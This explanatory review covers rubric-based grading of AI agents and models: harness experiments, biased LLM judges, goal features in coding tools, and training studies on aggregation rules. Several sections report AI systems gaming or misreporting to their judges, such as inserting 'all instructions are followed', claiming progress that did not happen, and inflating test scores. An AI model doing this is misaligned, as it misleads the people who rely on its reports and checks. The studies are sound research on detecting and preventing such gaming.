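The grader then clicked through the application's screens as a person would and checked its database. It scored the stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below the threshold for that criterion, the stage failed and the builder received a detailed explanation.

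A builder that fails a stage can still read what was wrong and fix it, whereas hard fails can leave a model in training with nothing to learn from.

With hard fails, a grader that marks a stage slightly too low will still send good work back, and the extra round takes time and money. Rajasekaran doesn't report the thresholds, or how often a stage with a good average failed because of one low mark.

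### What $200 bought

To test the harness, Rajasekaran gave it and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a program to make simple two-dimensional video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5.

| | Single agent | Planner, builder and grader |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Plan | None beyond the request | 16 features in ten stages |
| Playing a game | Characters appeared but did not respond to the controls | The player could move a character and play |

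The single agent's program looked plausible until Rajasekaran tried to play a game. The characters were not properly connected to the part of the program that ran the game, and nothing on the screen showed this. The harness produced a program with a working game, better editing tools and a consistent appearance. But a character sank into a platform after landing, and one level had a wall too high to jump over.

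The grader's findings were specific enough for the builder to act on. For example, one finding was that a tool for filling a rectangle placed tiles only at the start and end of a mouse drag. Prabaker and Wilson report that the grader also found a fault in how the program directed requests to its server, which the automated tests had missed.

The harness clearly did better, but the comparison doesn't show why. It had a planner that made the task far more ambitious, a grader, and 22 times as much money. The same $200 would have paid for 22 attempts by the single agent, and Rajasekaran didn't test whether the best of those would have worked. The comparison covers one request, with one run of each system, and the person who built the harness judged the results.

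Yan, Su and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for this kind of loop in *Harness-of-Harness*. Their system also has a planner, a developer and a separate tester, all using the same model. The planner must include both repairs and a small new capability in every round, so that the work doesn't become an endless series of fixes. They compared the system with the same coding agents working alone, using three pairings of model and harness on three software benchmarks. After three rounds, the loop scored higher in every case, with an average relative gain of 52 per cent. On FrontierSWE, one pairing's score rose from 22 per cent to almost 73 per cent over ten rounds.

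These results support planning, building and testing in repeated rounds, but neither they nor Rajasekaran's experiment isolates the effect of thresholds. Rajasekaran's report is one developer's account, with no controlled comparison between a harness that fails a stage on any low score and one that uses, say, a weighted sum.

### Fewer parts for a stronger model

Rajasekaran thinks every part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date. Rajasekaran's first attempt to simplify the harness cut too much at once and no longer matched the original's results, so the next attempt removed one part at a time.

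With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the builder no longer needed to work in sprints. The planner stayed, because without it the builder started coding immediately and made a program with fewer features. The grader stayed too, but it checked the application after a long period of building instead of after each feature. Rajasekaran found that the grader was now worth its cost only for work at the edge of what the model could do by itself.

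The new version's test was a request for a music production program that runs in a web browser. The work took 3 hours 50 minutes and cost $124.70:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First grading | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second grading | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
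| Third grading | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |

Grading accounted for only about 8 per cent of the cost. Acting on the grader's findings cost more, as the second and third builds together came to nearly $43.

In the first grading, the evaluator praised the program's appearance but found that several central features were display-only. For instance, users could see audio clips on the timeline but couldn't move them. In the second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. With a weighted sum, a high score for appearance could have made up for these omissions.

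In the end, Rajasekaran could make a short piece of music by giving instructions to an agent inside the program. But Claude can't hear, so the grader was less useful for musical taste. Prabaker and Wilson report that listeners thought the program was well developed but the music was poor. Adding a dimension for musical quality wouldn't have helped, because the grader couldn't judge it.

### Lenient graders

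Rajasekaran separated the builder from the grader because agents tend to praise their own work confidently, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The problem is worst for matters of taste, where no test can show that the agent is wrong.

A separate grader is also a language model, and tends to be generous to text and code from language models. Rajasekaran's early graders identified real faults, but then judged them minor and approved the work. They also tested only the obvious features. Rajasekaran read their logs, looked for verdicts that a person would dispute, and changed the instructions to correct them. After several rounds the marks seemed reasonable, though the grader still missed small layout problems and faults in less prominent features. Even so, it was much easier to make a separate grader sceptical than to make a builder criticise its own work.

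Leniency often comes from focusing on the wrong things. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that judges of code give too much credit for clear names, tidy structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the code runs. In one case, a judge gave 4 out of 5 where a person gave 2. Rajasekaran's grader was partly protected against this because it used the program as well as reading the code.

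Judges may also favour agents from their own model family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four language models scored conversations in which AI agents handled customer complaints. Each judge favoured agents from its own family most, though GPT-5 did so much less than the other three. A detailed rubric doesn't remove the bias, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The bias grew with the length of the work on a medical benchmark and a coding benchmark, possibly because longer work is harder to assess.

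*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that many earlier studies mistook accuracy for bias, since a strong model that prefers its own answer to a weak model's may simply be right. This argument is weaker for the complaint study, because the four families can't all have produced the best conversations. A council could reduce the risk by using a grader from a different family, but Rajasekaran used Claude in both roles, so the experiment doesn't show how much that would help.

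### Setting goals in current tools

Several companies now offer ordinary users simpler versions of this loop. These versions differ in who writes the criteria and who decides whether the work meets them.

| Tool | Who writes the criteria | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|
| Goals in Deep Agents Code | The agent drafts them and the user normally reviews them | A grading model, which the user can choose |
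| Rubrics in Deep Agents Code | The user | A grading model, which the user can choose |
| Goals in Claude Code | The user, as a single condition | A small separate model |
| Outcomes on Anthropic's platform | The user, as a rubric | A separate grader |
| Goals in Codex | The user, with Codex's help if wanted | The agent itself, against evidence |

LangChain, the software company that makes the coding agent Deep Agents Code, recommends a goal for users who know what result they want and a rubric for those who already know their criteria. The agent turns a goal into acceptance criteria, which the user can accept, edit or send back before work begins. Skipping this review saves time but lets the agent define success for its own work. If the agent misunderstood the request, its criteria would probably contain the same misunderstanding.

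A rubric can apply to one task or to every later task until the user removes it. In both cases, the user can limit the number of grading rounds.

Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes the equivalent in Claude Code, its coding agent. The user writes one completion condition, and after each turn a small, fast model judges whether Claude has met it, has not met it yet, or cannot meet it. The criterion is binary, but the model also returns a reason, which Claude uses as guidance for the next turn.

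The checking model is given only the conversation and can't open files or run commands, so Anthropic advises users to write conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate, such as the printed result of a test. This kind of check would work poorly for the bus report's sources, because if Claude wrote that it had verified them all, the checking model couldn't open them to confirm it.

Anthropic's outcomes feature, which graded the Costco spreadsheet, is for work that needs a rubric. The company suggests that users without a rubric give Claude a good example, ask what makes it good, and turn the answer into criteria. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes Spiral, a customer's writing tool that scores each draft against a publisher's editorial principles and the user's voice, and returns only the drafts that meet the required standard. This is Anthropic's description of its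 own product, and it includes no independent measure of whether the drafts improved.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, gained goals on 30 April 2026, as Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, noted. Codex keeps working until it judges the goal complete or reaches its budget. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* recommends that a goal state six things:

- the result the user wants
- the evidence that will prove it
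- what must not get worse
- which files and tools Codex may use
- how Codex should choose what to try next
- when it should stop and report that it is stuck

In one example, Codex's goal is to make an online checkout respond within 120 milliseconds for 95 per cent of requests, without breaking any correctness tests. A broken test is a hard fail, so the goal isn't complete even if the checkout is fast enough.

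OpenAI warns against using a goal when it's unclear what counts as finished, such as "Make this better." For research, it suggests asking for a report that separates confirmed findings from approximate results and claims that Codex couldn't check. The council could use that advice to stop an agent from hiding gaps in its evidence. But the council would still have to decide what makes a report good, and the agent that wrote the report would also declare it finished.

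### Scores that rise while the work gets no better

An agent can game its judge during a single job, without any training. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 college application essays written by people. GPT-3.5 played both author and judge. The judge marked each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall mark, and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times.

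People with a background in the humanities marked the same drafts with the same rubric. Three of them read each draft, and none saw two versions of the same essay. Their marks were similar to the judge's for the original essays but much lower for the rewritten ones. In the last round, their marks fell while the judge's stayed high.

The scores for separate dimensions help explain the gap. Grammar scores from both the judge and the people kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the human scores either stopped rising after the first rewrite or fell in the last few rounds. So the feedback worked only for grammar, which had the clearest rules, and not for the three dimensions that depended on taste.

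Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier exchange, gave marks close to the human ones, so poor judging alone doesn't explain the gap. The gap grew when the author and the judge shared a longer history, and was no longer statistically significant when they saw different amounts of it. This supports giving the grader a separate context, though with so few essays it doesn't prove that the gap had disappeared.

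Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and the judge misread the rubric in the same ways because they were the same model. This would explain how gaming could appear after only five rounds, since the author would not have to search for misreadings it already shared with the judge.

When GPT-4 was both author and judge, the judge's marks were still too high, but the human marks rose in the later drafts. Both models are now old, and Pan and colleagues didn't test one model as author with a different one as judge, so their results don't show that current agents make essays worse over five rounds.

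But newer agents still mistake activity for progress. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), a preliminary study, had an agent repeatedly change its work and measured the effect on simulated users whom the agent couldn't reach. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56 per cent of the rounds brought no gain or made the result worse. When the agent used its own verdicts to decide which changes to keep, it kept them all, and the final result was 19 per cent below the best it had reached.

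A strong separate judge did not solve the problem. It could read the full work, the latest change and its own earlier verdicts, yet 44 per cent of the changes it accepted made the work worse, and it rejected 38 per cent of the real improvements. On another task, where the work contained everything needed to check it, the same judge accepted no false progress. Park and Choi conclude that what a judge can see matters more than how capable it is. A judge can check the bus report's arithmetic from the page but can't tell from the page whether the report helps councillors reach a decision, so a better model judge may not be able to replace a few councillors who read the draft.

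They also tried telling the agent only whether its change had been accepted, without showing it the users' measurements. The average result was 110, compared with 113 when the agent saw the measurements. In this small pilot, most of the benefit therefore came from refusing bad changes. Written comments can still be useful, because Rajasekaran's builder needed a description of which button was broken, and a number couldn't provide that.

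Agents can game measurements as well as opinions. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues in which agents repeatedly revised code to raise a test score that was easy to compute. The score rose without any gain on the real task in 73.8 per cent of attempts to speed up programs for graphics chips and 46.8 per cent of attempts on a second set of problems. A check that needs no judgement is therefore safe only if it covers what people want from the work.

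Keeping earlier drafts is one simple protection. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a language model that revised its answers without a judge made them longer. Its ninth answer beat its sixth in only 40 per cent of comparisons, because it had kept revisions that made the answer worse. With a judge, the fourth answer beat the original every time. The council could save every version of its report and ask a councillor who hasn't seen the marks to compare the last one with the best of the earlier ones. Rajasekaran preferred some of the middle designs, which suggests that the last version won't always be the best.

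## Experiments on weighted sums and hard fails in training

Researchers in four recent studies trained language models under different aggregation rules and compared the results.

### Higher coverage and worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has the most detailed comparison. If its argument about easily met criteria is right, a model trained on a weighted sum will collect easy points and neglect hard ones. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions, most of which had rubrics of 20 to 30 yes-or-no criteria. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight answers per question. They ran each main version three times with different random starting conditions.

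They then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria, which are specific to each question and resemble the ones used in training. Appropriateness is the score on another set of HealthBench criteria, written by practising physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text. These are *held-out criteria*, kept out of training and used only to check whether quality rose with the score. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both measures, and a different model supplied the training rewards.

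| Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| After training on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| After training with ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. ProRubric, the grouping method the paper proposes, did better on both measures, but appropriateness still fell below its level before training. The larger model followed the same pattern. Its appropriateness fell from 62.5 before training to 29.5 with the weighted sum and 45.8 with ProRubric.

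One user in the test set wrote only "My baby has a fever." The model trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. The ProRubric model replied with 5,277 characters and met both.

When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model every 50 steps, appropriateness under the weighted sum had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first test. A developer who tracked only coverage would have thought the model was improving.

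These results depend on how well DeepSeek-V4-Pro grades. On answers that physicians had also marked, its agreement with them was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. Two other judge models also ranked the untrained model first, ProRubric second and the weighted sum last. But one of them, from the same family as the training judge, measured a loss of only 8 points for the weighted sum, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Mahmoud and colleagues earlier saw a similar reversal, which they attributed to rubrics that didn't specify important faults.

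### What the reward paid for before training

The paper's ProRubric method uses all-or-nothing groups of criteria with failure clauses. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, which serve as dimensions, and rewrites each group as one description.

One training question came from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric had 32 criteria, which ProRubric reduced to four dimensions:

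| Dimension | Weight | What makes an answer fail (examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | Treating the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | Giving only harmless explanations, or a definite diagnosis |
| Expected examinations and tests | 36 | Leaving out scans of both painful areas |
| Clear communication | 20 | Using medical terms without explaining them |

The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. This let them see what each rule would encourage without training anything.

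| Edit | Weighted sum | Original criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Rewording alone moved the reward by about a point, so differences of that size mean little. Merely naming an item added 7.3 points, which is far more. Under the weighted sum, an answer could lose its key advice, gain one empty mention and score higher. Grouping the criteria removed the reward for the mention, and ProRubric also penalized the needless test.

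ProRubric's penalty for deleting the key advice was still small. One likely reason is that the untrained model's answers already failed many dimensions. A hard fail discourages a fault only if the answer would otherwise earn credit on that dimension.

### Which change made the difference

ProRubric differs from the weighted sum in its grouping, its wording and its failure clauses. To separate the effects of these differences, the researchers trained more versions of the 4B model, again three times each.

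| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without explicit failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
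| ProRubric with partial credit for each dimension | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness. Length had seemed a likely cause of the problem because training on the weighted sum had made answers about four times as long. Changing the weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalised needless tests.

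Putting the original criteria into all-or-nothing groups, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that the aggregation rule itself did much of the harm. But the other versions weaken the case for hard fails as the remedy. A partial-credit version, in which the judge marked each dimension from 0 to 3 so that one fault didn't lose the whole dimension, gave almost the same result. Having the judge give one overall mark for the original checklist, with no grouping, rewriting or failure clauses, worked as well as ProRubric and scored slightly higher on the 8B model (47.6 against 45.8).

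Removing the failure clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points, which is less than the spread between ProRubric's three runs (39.8, 36.2 and 34.5). The test also removed only sentences with explicit failure wording, so some of the clauses' meaning may have remained elsewhere in the descriptions.

The researchers don't claim that all-or-nothing groups are the best rule. They point out that none of the successful versions scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. An overall mark could still include an implicit hard fail, although the rubric doesn't specify one.

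ProRubric had a clearer advantage on science questions, where it recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness. The overall mark and the grouped but unchanged criteria each recovered at most 3.2. Science criteria often require a full derivation, and the researchers think a judge struggles to apply several such criteria at once unless they are combined into a coherent description.

#### Other ways to limit the damage

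Adding one missing criterion to the weighted sum helped nearly as much as regrouping all the others. The new criterion required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. It raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum, from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric and from 36.7 to 44.1 under the overall mark. The researchers don't count it as part of their method, because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' held-out criteria. The result is still a good reason for the council to write such a criterion, which would take only a minute.

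A penalty for drifting from the original model also helped, but its effect depended on the reward. At a medium strength, ProRubric scored higher than the weighted sum on both appropriateness (48.0 against 27.9) and coverage (30.5 against 27.7). At the highest strength, both models stayed close to the original and learned little. The researchers didn't try the penalty with the overall mark, so ProRubric's large lead over the weighted sum may not be specific to hard fails.

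The best appropriateness score came from a model trained without a reward, by imitating example answers. The dataset's creators had chosen each answer as the best of six candidates by rubric score. The model's appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's, and its coverage matched ProRubric's. The same kind of score can therefore be fairly safe for choosing examples even if it is harmful as a target for 300 steps of training. However, at the 8B size, the imitation-trained model's score on GPQA-Diamond's science questions fell by 12 points, while both reward-trained models gained about seven.

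### Why ProRubric stayed below the untrained model

ProRubric still adds its dimensions together. In the car accident rubric, an answer that doesn't recognise the emergency loses 59 of 233 points but can earn the other 174, about 75 per cent of the total.

On 35 medical questions, adding relevant content that nobody had asked for also raised the weighted sum by 41.4 points and ProRubric's reward by 48.8. ProRubric gives little credit for an empty mention, but it gives a lot for a substantive paragraph, even if the patient doesn't need it. After training with ProRubric, the model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000.

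The untrained model had an advantage on this measure because its short, cautious answers seldom buried the main point, though they met few of the detailed requirements (its coverage was 26.6). Two judges that compared answers without a rubric disagreed about whether the longer answers were better overall. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric to the untrained model in about two-thirds of the pairs it could decide, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80 per cent.

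### Why writing improved under a weighted sum

The researchers also trained models on science, dialogue and writing. To compare the four fields, they used another measure of appropriateness with the same general criteria in each, such as whether an answer deals with the main request first and leaves out unhelpful material. They then edited answers in each field to see what the weighted sum rewarded.

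| | Medicine | Science | Dialogue | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness before training | 50.0 | 52.2 | 45.6 | 38.9 |
| Change after the weighted sum | −28.9 | −11.2 | −7.1 | +16.0 |
| Change after ProRubric | −15.6 | −3.7 | −0.3 | +24.3 |
| Reward for naming an item | +7.3 | −0.8 | +2.4 | +1.3 |
| Reward for adding unrequested material | +22.7 | +10.8 | +17.9 | +18.9 |

Adding an empty mention or unrequested material raised scores most in medicine, which was also the field where answers worsened most. In writing, an empty mention barely raised the score, which ruled out the easiest way to gain points. But unrequested material raised the score substantially, and it made answers more repetitive or padded in writing than in any other field. By this reasoning, writing should have become worse too.

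*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not establish the cause. It suggests that a model trained on writing may work new material into a text instead of adding it at the end. However, a follow-up test found that position made little difference to the reward when the amount of material was similar. Writing also had the lowest score before training, so it had the most room to improve. More detail may be welcome in a story but unwelcome in advice to a worried parent. Both the tasks and the rubrics differed between fields, so four fields are too few to identify the cause.

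### When every answer gets the same reward

The single-dimension version of ProRubric comes closest to scoring an answer pass or fail. The judge reads one description of everything the answer must do and returns one verdict. In about two-thirds of this version's groups of eight answers, all eight received the same reward, so those groups provided no training signal for GRPO.

If each answer passes independently with probability p, the chance that all eight get the same verdict is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸:

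| Chance that an answer passes | Chance that all eight get the same verdict |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 5% | 66% |

The figures are the same if the model passes 80, 90 or 95 per cent of the time. If every question were equally hard, identical rewards in two-thirds of groups would mean the model almost always failed or almost always passed. But a rubric set probably contains both very hard and very easy questions. Four dimensions with different weights make ties much less common because they allow up to 16 different scores.

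In this experiment, appropriateness was as high as with several dimensions, and coverage was only 1.5 points lower. The signal could become much weaker for a task that the model rarely completes, such as a council report that must meet every criterion in a long rubric.

### A pass-or-fail reward for explicit instructions

An all-or-nothing score can work well when a model already passes fairly often. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used one to train Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow detailed instructions. A typical request asked for five to eight hikes in order of duration, with each trail's name in a particular format. The experiments used three rewards: 1 if the answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise, the fraction of criteria met, and the average of those two.

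They tested the results on their own benchmark of 1,645 conversations with criteria written by experts:

| Reward | One complex request | Instructions from earlier turns | Standing instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction of criteria | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Average of the two | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

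The all-or-nothing reward had the highest average. The untrained model already passed about half the benchmark, so if the training requests were of similar difficulty, many groups would have contained both passes and failures. He et al. suggest that the strict reward made the model try to meet all the criteria instead of a convenient subset. They add that a fractional reward may be noisier because it depends on each of the judge's verdicts.

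The ranking should be treated with caution because the benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion, which is the same rule the winning reward used. A benchmark that gave partial credit might have favoured the fractional reward. The results also vary oddly between categories, with the fractional reward worst for single requests and best for instructions from earlier turns. The last row contains an error, since its three scores average 52.8 but the published average is 55.7, the same as the first score. If the three scores are right, the mixed reward did worst, and the results no longer improve steadily as the reward becomes stricter. He and colleagues call the comparison preliminary and leave weighted sums for later work.

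The task also suits a strict rule unusually well. If a user asks for trail names in bold and gets italics, the answer has plainly failed to follow the instruction, whereas a council report that omits one useful point may still be good.

In early runs, the model inserted claims such as "all instructions are followed" to influence the judge. He and colleagues therefore added two criteria to every rubric, one against such self-praise and one against unfinished answers. The reward was all-or-nothing, so both criteria acted as hard fails. Sample answers improved, but they didn't measure by how much.

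### Adding vetoes during training

Those two criteria were the same for every request, and the researchers had to notice the problem before they could write them. *CARE* describes a way to write such criteria automatically for each request while the model trains. Beforehand, GPT-4.1 writes a reference answer to every request. At each training step, a judge then compares the model's highest-scoring answer with the reference and does one of two things:

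- If the answer met a criterion by exploiting a loophole, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that forbids the trick. The added criteria act as vetoes.
- If the judge finds no trick, it looks for the most important difference in quality and turns it into an ordinary criterion, or sharpens an existing one.

In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, and the rubric required only that the output be a script. The model returned a Python program. Because the reference was a broadcast, the judge added a criterion that ruled out programming scripts.

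The researchers tested the veto by training Qwen2.5-7B-Base with only the first kind of revision. In one version, an added criterion could cancel the reward, and in the other it counted as one more item in the average.

| Training method | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checklist | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| Anti-gaming criteria, averaged | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| Anti-gaming criteria with a veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
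| Anti-gaming criteria with a veto, no reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |
| Quality criteria only, no veto | 9.3 | 81.1 | 2.98 |
| Both kinds of criteria, with a veto | 10.7 | 83.9 | 3.15 |

The FollowBench figure is the average number of difficulty levels, out of five, that the model completes in a row from the easiest.

The veto did better than averaging on all three benchmarks. This is the most direct evidence for a hard fail in the four studies, because the veto was the only difference in how the two versions handled added criteria. The comparison is imperfect because the judge writes criteria in response to the model's behaviour, so the two versions' criteria probably diverged during training. The researchers repeated the full method with three random starting conditions but report only one set of results for this comparison, and the gap on FollowBench is small.

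In the version without reference answers, the judge had to detect tricks from its own knowledge. Two stronger models both agreed with only 65.3 per cent of its decisions, compared with 95.2 per cent when the judge had a reference. Training with these less reliable vetoes gave worse results on InfoBench and FollowBench than training with the original checklist and no veto.

The ordinary quality criteria, which had no veto, also raised Arena-Hard scores more than the anti-gaming criteria did. In a separate 300-step comparison against the reference answers, the version with only the ordinary criteria improved quickly but began to decline around step 200. The version with only anti-gaming criteria and a veto was steadier but reached a lower level. Only the full method kept improving. These results suggest that a veto can protect a useful score from gaming but does little to make it more useful.

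The full method added 41 per cent to the time for each training step, not counting the work of writing the references. It also needs someone to supply a good answer for comparison. The council has no such answer for its question about buses, so a judge looking for tricks in its reports would be closer to the version without references.

### Reducing credit when a prerequisite is missing

One criterion can also depend on another without a hard fail. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the credit for a criterion when an answer doesn't meet the conditions that give that criterion value. Before training, a language model reads each rubric and links criteria to their prerequisites. A criterion keeps 60 per cent of its credit if a weak prerequisite is missing and 20 per cent if a strong one is. A third kind of link determines whether a criterion applies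 at all, so the criterion keeps no credit if the prerequisite is missing. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical caution should apply only if the answer gives medical advice.

Judges are often unsure, so the method works with probabilities. For each criterion, it calculates:

- Adjusted score = judge's score × the product of [a + (1 − a) × r] over all its prerequisites

Here a is the adjusted score of a prerequisite, between 0 and 1, and r is the share of credit that remains when that prerequisite is missing.

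In the council's rubric, the recommendation is well supported only if the report compares diesel and electric buses over the same number of years. Suppose the judge gives the recommendation 0.9 and the comparison 0.3, and the link between them is strong. The recommendation then counts as 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. A weighted sum would count it as the full 0.9, and a hard rule requiring at least 0.5 for the comparison would count it as 0.

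Lv and colleagues trained two models on medical, writing and legal tasks. They also tried a hard version of the same links, and a weighted sum in which they wrote each prerequisite into the text of the criterion that depended on it. The scores are averages over the three benchmarks, with three training runs for each of the main versions:

| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule for prerequisites | 64.0 | 64.1 |
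| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Weighted sum with prerequisites written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Reduced credit | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard rule did worse than ignoring the prerequisites, even though it used the same links as the best method. Lv and colleagues think the hard rule discarded valid credit whenever the judge was wrong or unsure about a prerequisite. They checked this on 300 human-labelled cases. When an answer really met a prerequisite, the hard rule kept 23 per cent of the dependent credit, compared with 65 per cent under the graded method. The hard rule also treated weak prerequisites as indispensable.

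The improvement depended on which criteria were linked. On the medical benchmark, linking criteria at random gave a score of 55.8, slightly below the weighted sum's 56.7, while the real links gave 62.9. Stronger reductions than the standard setting removed more undeserved credit but lowered the benchmark scores.

This study measured how well answers fitted a rubric, which is narrower than whether they were appropriate. The final scores came from a stronger judge applying the same kind of rubric that the models had trained on to new questions. In a separate blind comparison, people preferred the graded method's answers to the weighted sum's in 72.9 per cent of the pairs that weren't ties. They were also assessing fit to the rubric, and Lv and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish factual accuracy.

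Writing the prerequisites into the criteria gave about half of the improvement and needs no special software. The council could require that "the recommendation follows from a comparison over the same number of years". This criterion would cover two aspects, against the advice to keep each criterion to one, so a fail wouldn't show whether the agent should fix the comparison or the recommendation. The council's rubric already has a separate criterion for the comparison, and the result on that criterion would show which one to fix.

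### Whether the hard fail is what helps

The case against summing isolated criteria is stronger than the case for hard fails. In medicine, several rules reduced the damage from a weighted sum, and some of them allowed partial credit. To avoid that damage without letting a single fault cancel the reward, a developer can group the criteria, reduce credit when prerequisites are missing, or have the judge mark the whole answer with the rubric in view.

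Hard fails worked best when the condition was precise and a judge could check it reliably, as with explicit instructions or a trick that was obvious when compared with a reference answer. They worked badly when the judge was often wrong or the condition was not strictly necessary for a good response. This pattern is an inference from studies with different models and tasks, because no researcher varied the judge's accuracy and the rule's strictness together.

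On this evidence, the council's hard fail for an invented source would be safer in training than its accuracy threshold, which depends on a graded opinion. None of the four studies tested such a threshold on a whole report. They also trained models on single answers, so it's uncertain how the same rules would affect an agent that spends hours searching, calculating and revising.

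## How agents still raise their scores without improving the work

A model can collect points it hasn't earned, whatever the aggregation rule. Suppose a bus report says only that "the depot will need chargers". A careless judge might accept this as covering the cost of charging equipment. A careful judge would not, but even that judge might have to give full marks for accuracy to a report whose prices all match sources from 2015, because the council's rubric doesn't say how recent a source must be.

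In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two routes separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using GRPO and a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria. In each field they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also marked the answers, but training did not use its marks.

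### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues had several possible judges mark the untrained model's answers and compared each verdict with the panel's majority:

| Judge | Field | Agrees with the panel | Wrongly passes | Wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
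| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |

These are shares of all verdicts, so each row adds up to about 100. Because they include verdicts on criteria the answer met, they understate how easily an answer can get credit for a criterion it doesn't meet. For example, if the panel considered half of the science criteria unmet, GPT-4o-mini passed about 40 per cent of that half.

The table also covers only answers that nobody had trained to please the judge. To see what changed during training, the researchers tested the model on the same 300 questions every 25 steps. They looked at the criteria that the training judge credited for the first time since the previous test, and calculated an *exploitation rate*:

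- Exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40 per cent. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't count, which makes the measure conservative.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
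| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

In the medical run with the weak judge, the training judge's score kept rising, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. By the end, nearly two-thirds of the new credit was for things the panel thought the answers didn't do. Using a more capable model didn't prevent this, as that share also started near 39 per cent in medicine and rose by about 25 points for the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

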